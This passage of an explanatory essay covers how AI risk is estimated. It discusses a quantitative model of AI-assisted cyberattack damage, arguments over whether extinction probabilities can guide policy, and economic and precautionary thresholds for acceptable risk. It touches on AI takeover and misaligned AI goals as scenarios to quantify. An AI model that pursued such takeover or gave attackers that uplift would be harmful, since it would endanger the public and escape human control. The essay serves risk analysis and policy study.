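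The exact wording of a question also matters. In the same survey, FRI asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Many people would call it a restriction on AI, but people could dispute the answer to a question broad enough to cover every such case.

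### From a test score to yearly damage

For harms that already happen, researchers can go further and estimate how much worse AI makes them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. For each kind of attack,

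expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A small increase in every factor has a large effect on the total. If 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the total rises to about $57 million.

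The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because an attacker has to get through several, such as breaking in, gaining wider access and stealing data. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They decided against attack trees, the security version of fault trees, partly because there is too little data on individual networks. If AI raises the chance of getting through a bottleneck step from 10% to 50%, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed.

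One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using sources such as police reports and security companies. They then used two sets of tests to connect the factors to what AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

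An AI's score is used to indicate the hardest task it can complete. Nine cybersecurity experts considered several such tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the number of attackers, the chance of success and the other factors if criminals had an AI that could complete it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and answered again. This scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

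A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly damage. Each run uses only one expert, so the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every factor stay together. Bates's simulation of AI risk lost this connection by mixing different people's answers.

The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The proportional increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI that could complete every task in both sets of tests would raise the expected damage significantly further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

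Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One reason is that human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the rest, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. When the model also estimated the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were in places more than ten times the model's.

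The use of simulated experts may also explain why the expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Their answers suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers, and their ranges were often narrower than the original estimates. A narrower range can leave out rare, expensive cases, which lowers the average sharply. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 2% chance of costing $100 million, the average is about $3 million, and without the rare case it is $1 million.

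### Where this method stops

The cyber model can't simply be extended to superintelligence. Its scale ends when an AI completes every task in the tests. Two systems that complete them all get the same score, even if one is slightly better than a skilled hacker and the other could take over any computer. Harder tests would extend the scale, but someone would still have to judge what a score means outside the test. The nine experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers already varied more as the tasks became harder.

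The team also favoured scenarios that were common in the past, in which human attackers follow known steps. A superintelligence might choose its own targets or attack in a way that hasn't been catalogued. Researchers can ask how much AI increases ransomware losses because criminals caused such losses before AI was useful, but there is no yearly rate of AI takeovers to use as a baseline. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that modellers already have to rely heavily on experts' judgement for nearer AI risks because they lack precedents. For superintelligence, those experts would have no similar attacks to learn from.

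Finally, the model measures damage in dollars per year, which suits a harm that recurs and that society can pay to repair. A thousand attacks that each cost $100 million count the same as one that costs $100 billion, though only the large one might bring down a power grid. To estimate existential risk, a modeller would also need Baum's second probability, the chance that the damage becomes permanent, and tests of hacking ability don't show whether survivors could rebuild.

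## Using uncertain estimates in decisions

Estimates of cybercrime losses can draw on records of real attacks, but no such records exist for extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government restricting people's freedom, unlike a person betting on a horse, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They doubt, for example, that a speculative risk could justify stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify.

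Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use a base rate, but they think nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to provide one.

Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but those estimates don't address whether people could control AGI.

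One way to choose an estimate is to trust the judgement of someone with a good record. But in the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile risk estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from past scores which forecaster to believe, because someone can do well on ordinary questions and still greatly exaggerate rare risks.

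Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1%. F is better, but they differ on only one question in a hundred, and the difference in their scores is tiny compared with the variation due to chance. Being 95% sure that F would score higher would require about a hundred million forecasts from each under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

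These numbers assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. If a forecaster is right to give each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Organisers could therefore detect people who exaggerate rare risks by asking them many questions about rare events. But this wouldn't show that someone who is accurate about floods and bank failures is also accurate about extinction.

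Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about existential risk. Logarithmic scoring also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that other biases might push estimates down but find the arguments for those less persuasive, and they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

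They would still use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if existential risk were negligible. They also want governments not to restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

### Whether governments can do without a number

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, argues similarly in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is already an estimate, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor even hint at a figure. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times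 too high for the label, which implies that an optimist's figure would be about 0.015%.

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda is far less likely, and percentages can express the difference. Alexander accepts that a percentage doesn't show how much its author knows. For example, you would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you know is fair and to one you suspect is biased in an unknown direction.

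Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this, but they object to using such weakly supported numbers in policy. The strength of the evidence does matter for decisions. Before betting on the suspect coin, it would be worth paying for a few test tosses, which would be pointless with a coin you knew was fair. But this is a reason to report the evidence along with the number, and to pay for more evidence.

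Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman describes someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise that risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. The inconsistency would have been much harder to notice if the person had only said "extremely unlikely" and "quite worried".

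Changes in an estimate can be informative too. Hickman gives the example of Metaculus, where the estimated probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were giving contradictory opinions at the time. But that question had a deadline and plenty of fresh evidence, whereas a rise in p(doom) might only mean that forecasters have influenced one another.

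A wide range of estimates can also be enough to settle a choice. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. The cost of the precaution matters as well. Imagine that outside testing of new AI models would cost $10 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. A government that valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million would break even when

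risk × 1/10 × $8,000 trillion = $10 billion,

which is a risk of about 0.001%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Yampolskiy's 99% both favour the tests, and so would 0.015%. But if a pause in AI development had the same effect and cost $50 trillion, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 6%. For that decision, it matters a great deal whether the right figure is 0.38% or 10%.

The calculation counts only people alive now. If it also counted every future generation, the break-even risk could become so small that preventing extinction would outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Their comparison is a good reason to distrust decisions that depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge value, but it is a weak argument against a $10 billion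 precaution when the risk is 1%.

The assumption that a policy reduces the risk by a tenth may be harder to defend than the p(doom) itself. Another reader of their essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but stopping preparations for that reason would be a mistake. A government needs to know how much each option would change the risk, which it can't learn from a p(doom) alone.

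*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) adds that people can accurately forecast the wrong thing. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments could agree on a 10% risk but need different policies because one feared a stolen model and the other a slow loss of jobs and influence. Harford also notes that people often make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation. For example, Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised the forecasts that had come true.

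Charts and simulations can make a guess look more reliable than it is. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls this "illusory objectivity" and compares today's AI forecasts with the population models of the 1970s, which predicted environmental collapse. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about elaborate models, but it doesn't show that today's forecasts are wrong.

### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

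A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the risk, making the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

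Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The theory, the model or the arithmetic can be wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A particle collider in New York ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored a selection bias, because people can only look back from a planet that has survived.

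For a risk of one in a billion, the correction almost always raises the estimate, because almost any fallback figure is higher. A 10% estimate can move either way. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it barely moves at all, staying between 9.99% and 10.09% whatever the risk would be if the argument failed. Arguments about superintelligence are surely less reliable than that. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the result depends heavily on what someone would believe without the argument:

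- if the risk would then be 1%, the estimate falls from 10% to 5.5%
- if it would be 10%, the estimate stays the same
- if it would be 30%, the estimate rises to 20%.

Someone who falls back on Freitas-Groff's base rates, which range from 0.03% to 4%, should lower a 10% estimate to between 5% and 7%, but someone who thinks the argument's most likely flaw is overlooking several routes to disaster should raise it.

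Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed has the largest effect on extreme estimates. David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six steps gave a risk of 0.00002%. If there is a 10% chance that the six-step argument is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is about 0.1%, or 5,000 times as high. Similarly, a 99% estimate falls to about 90% if there is a 10% chance of a flaw and the risk would then be 10%. The correction applies only to the output of an argument, so a person whose stated belief already allows for being wrong should not make it again.

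Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the corrected figure is a guess. They are right, but a rough guess is enough to show that one in five million is far too confident. Ord and colleagues also explain that adding independent arguments can make the unknown part smaller. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, began with the argument that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, then added separate reasons for thinking the Earth would be safe even if they didn't, including the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays have been hitting for a very long time.

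Extra arguments help much less if they all share a false assumption. Most methods for estimating AI risk rely on the judgement of overlapping groups of people, so agreement between them protects less against error than it did for the collider.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Governments could also start from the benefits and ask how much risk would be worth taking to get them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner do this for AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. They imagine a planner who acts for the whole of humanity and has two options. Without such AI in control, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With it, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, but there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once. The planner is indifferent when

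p = 1 − (welfare without AI in control / welfare with safe AI in control).

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the welfare from consuming C times a bare minimum:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

The number θ measures risk aversion. As θ approaches 1, the formula becomes log C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however high consumption already is. If θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, and someone who consumes 100 times the minimum already has 99% of the greatest possible welfare. Further growth could add at most the remaining 1%, which is far less than extinction would take away.

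The table shows the highest acceptable risk when growth is 30% and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The middle column gives the published results.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable p(doom) | If people now consume 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.54% |

Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic and conclude that humanity should build such AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. However, their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would fit someone who spends $47,000 a year and could survive on $1. The last column repeats the calculation with a ratio of 100, which might suit someone who spends $47,000 and needs at least $470. The acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 is then 22 times as high. A planner who put the risk at 1% would reject the AI under the published assumption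 but accept it with a ratio of 100.

The speed of growth matters much less. At θ = 1.5, the published limit is 0.11% if AI raises growth to 5% a year and 0.30% if it raises growth to 40%. Because of discounting, the same planner would accept the AI even if it were certain to cause extinction, as long as that happened at least 196 years later. Everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of discounted welfare. Anyone who thinks people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive today will find that hard to accept.

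Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption grows by 30% a year, this sacrifice amounts to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later.

The model leaves out some benefits, such as cures for diseases, and including them would raise the acceptable risk. It also rules out very fast growth while people remain in charge, so the planner can't choose slower but safer progress. No such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision instead. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks.

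### Limits on tolerable risk

In dangerous industries such as nuclear power, regulators can set a limit on the risk and require the operator to show that a design stays below it. This puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than on the project's critics, the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

Ord and colleagues show how to turn a limit on expected deaths into a limit on probability. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that might kill all eight billion people, the highest acceptable probability is

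1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million.

The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, one of the lowest in the 2022 tournament. That equals 8,000 expected deaths, so AI development would fail this test even on a sceptic's figures. But the limit of 1,000 is only an illustration, and it ignores the lives that AI might save.

A limit also has to specify what it covers. If it allowed each AI company a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, ten companies that used their full allowance would together create a risk of about 9.5% over a decade.

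No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable. Freese points out in *The Threshold Problem* (2026) that the person who judges a 1% risk acceptable may have billions invested in going ahead, while other people bear much of the danger. Hickman suggests that policymakers begin by deciding what risk they consider unacceptable, which they could do without agreeing on how large the risk is now.

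Insurance pricing could help quantify part of the risk. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have to write down their assumptions, which others could criticise. The method suits disasters after which insurers can still pay and customers can still claim, so it could inform an estimate of extinction risk only indirectly.

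### Precaution, one step at a time

Precautionary principles require action against a possible harm once it is likely and severe enough, even if people can't measure it well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of their appeal to the fact that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Such a principle seems well suited to AI risk because it requires only a rough judgement that the risk has passed a threshold.

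Dangerous risks usually build up over many decisions, as they could if a regulator approved 1,000 small uses of AI one by one. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Time for Caution* (2020) that a precautionary principle is effective only if it governs a whole series of choices. For example, a rule that forbids any release with a 1% or higher chance of causing a catastrophe would allow a company to release a new model every three months if each had a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the 40 releases would create a risk of about 3.9%.

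Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge one release or all 40. She expects culture and politics to determine which view prevails, and the world's short-sighted response to climate change makes her pessimistic.

A regulator could instead set a total for the decade. A limit of 1% spread evenly over 40 releases would allow about 0.025% for each. But Thoma warns that people often disregard risks they have already survived. After 20 safe releases, the company can truthfully say that the earlier danger is over and that the next model adds only a little risk. The threshold is also vague, so no single release seems to cross it. To enforce the total, the regulator would have to tell a model with a 0.025% risk from one with a 0.1% risk, and no existing test can do that.
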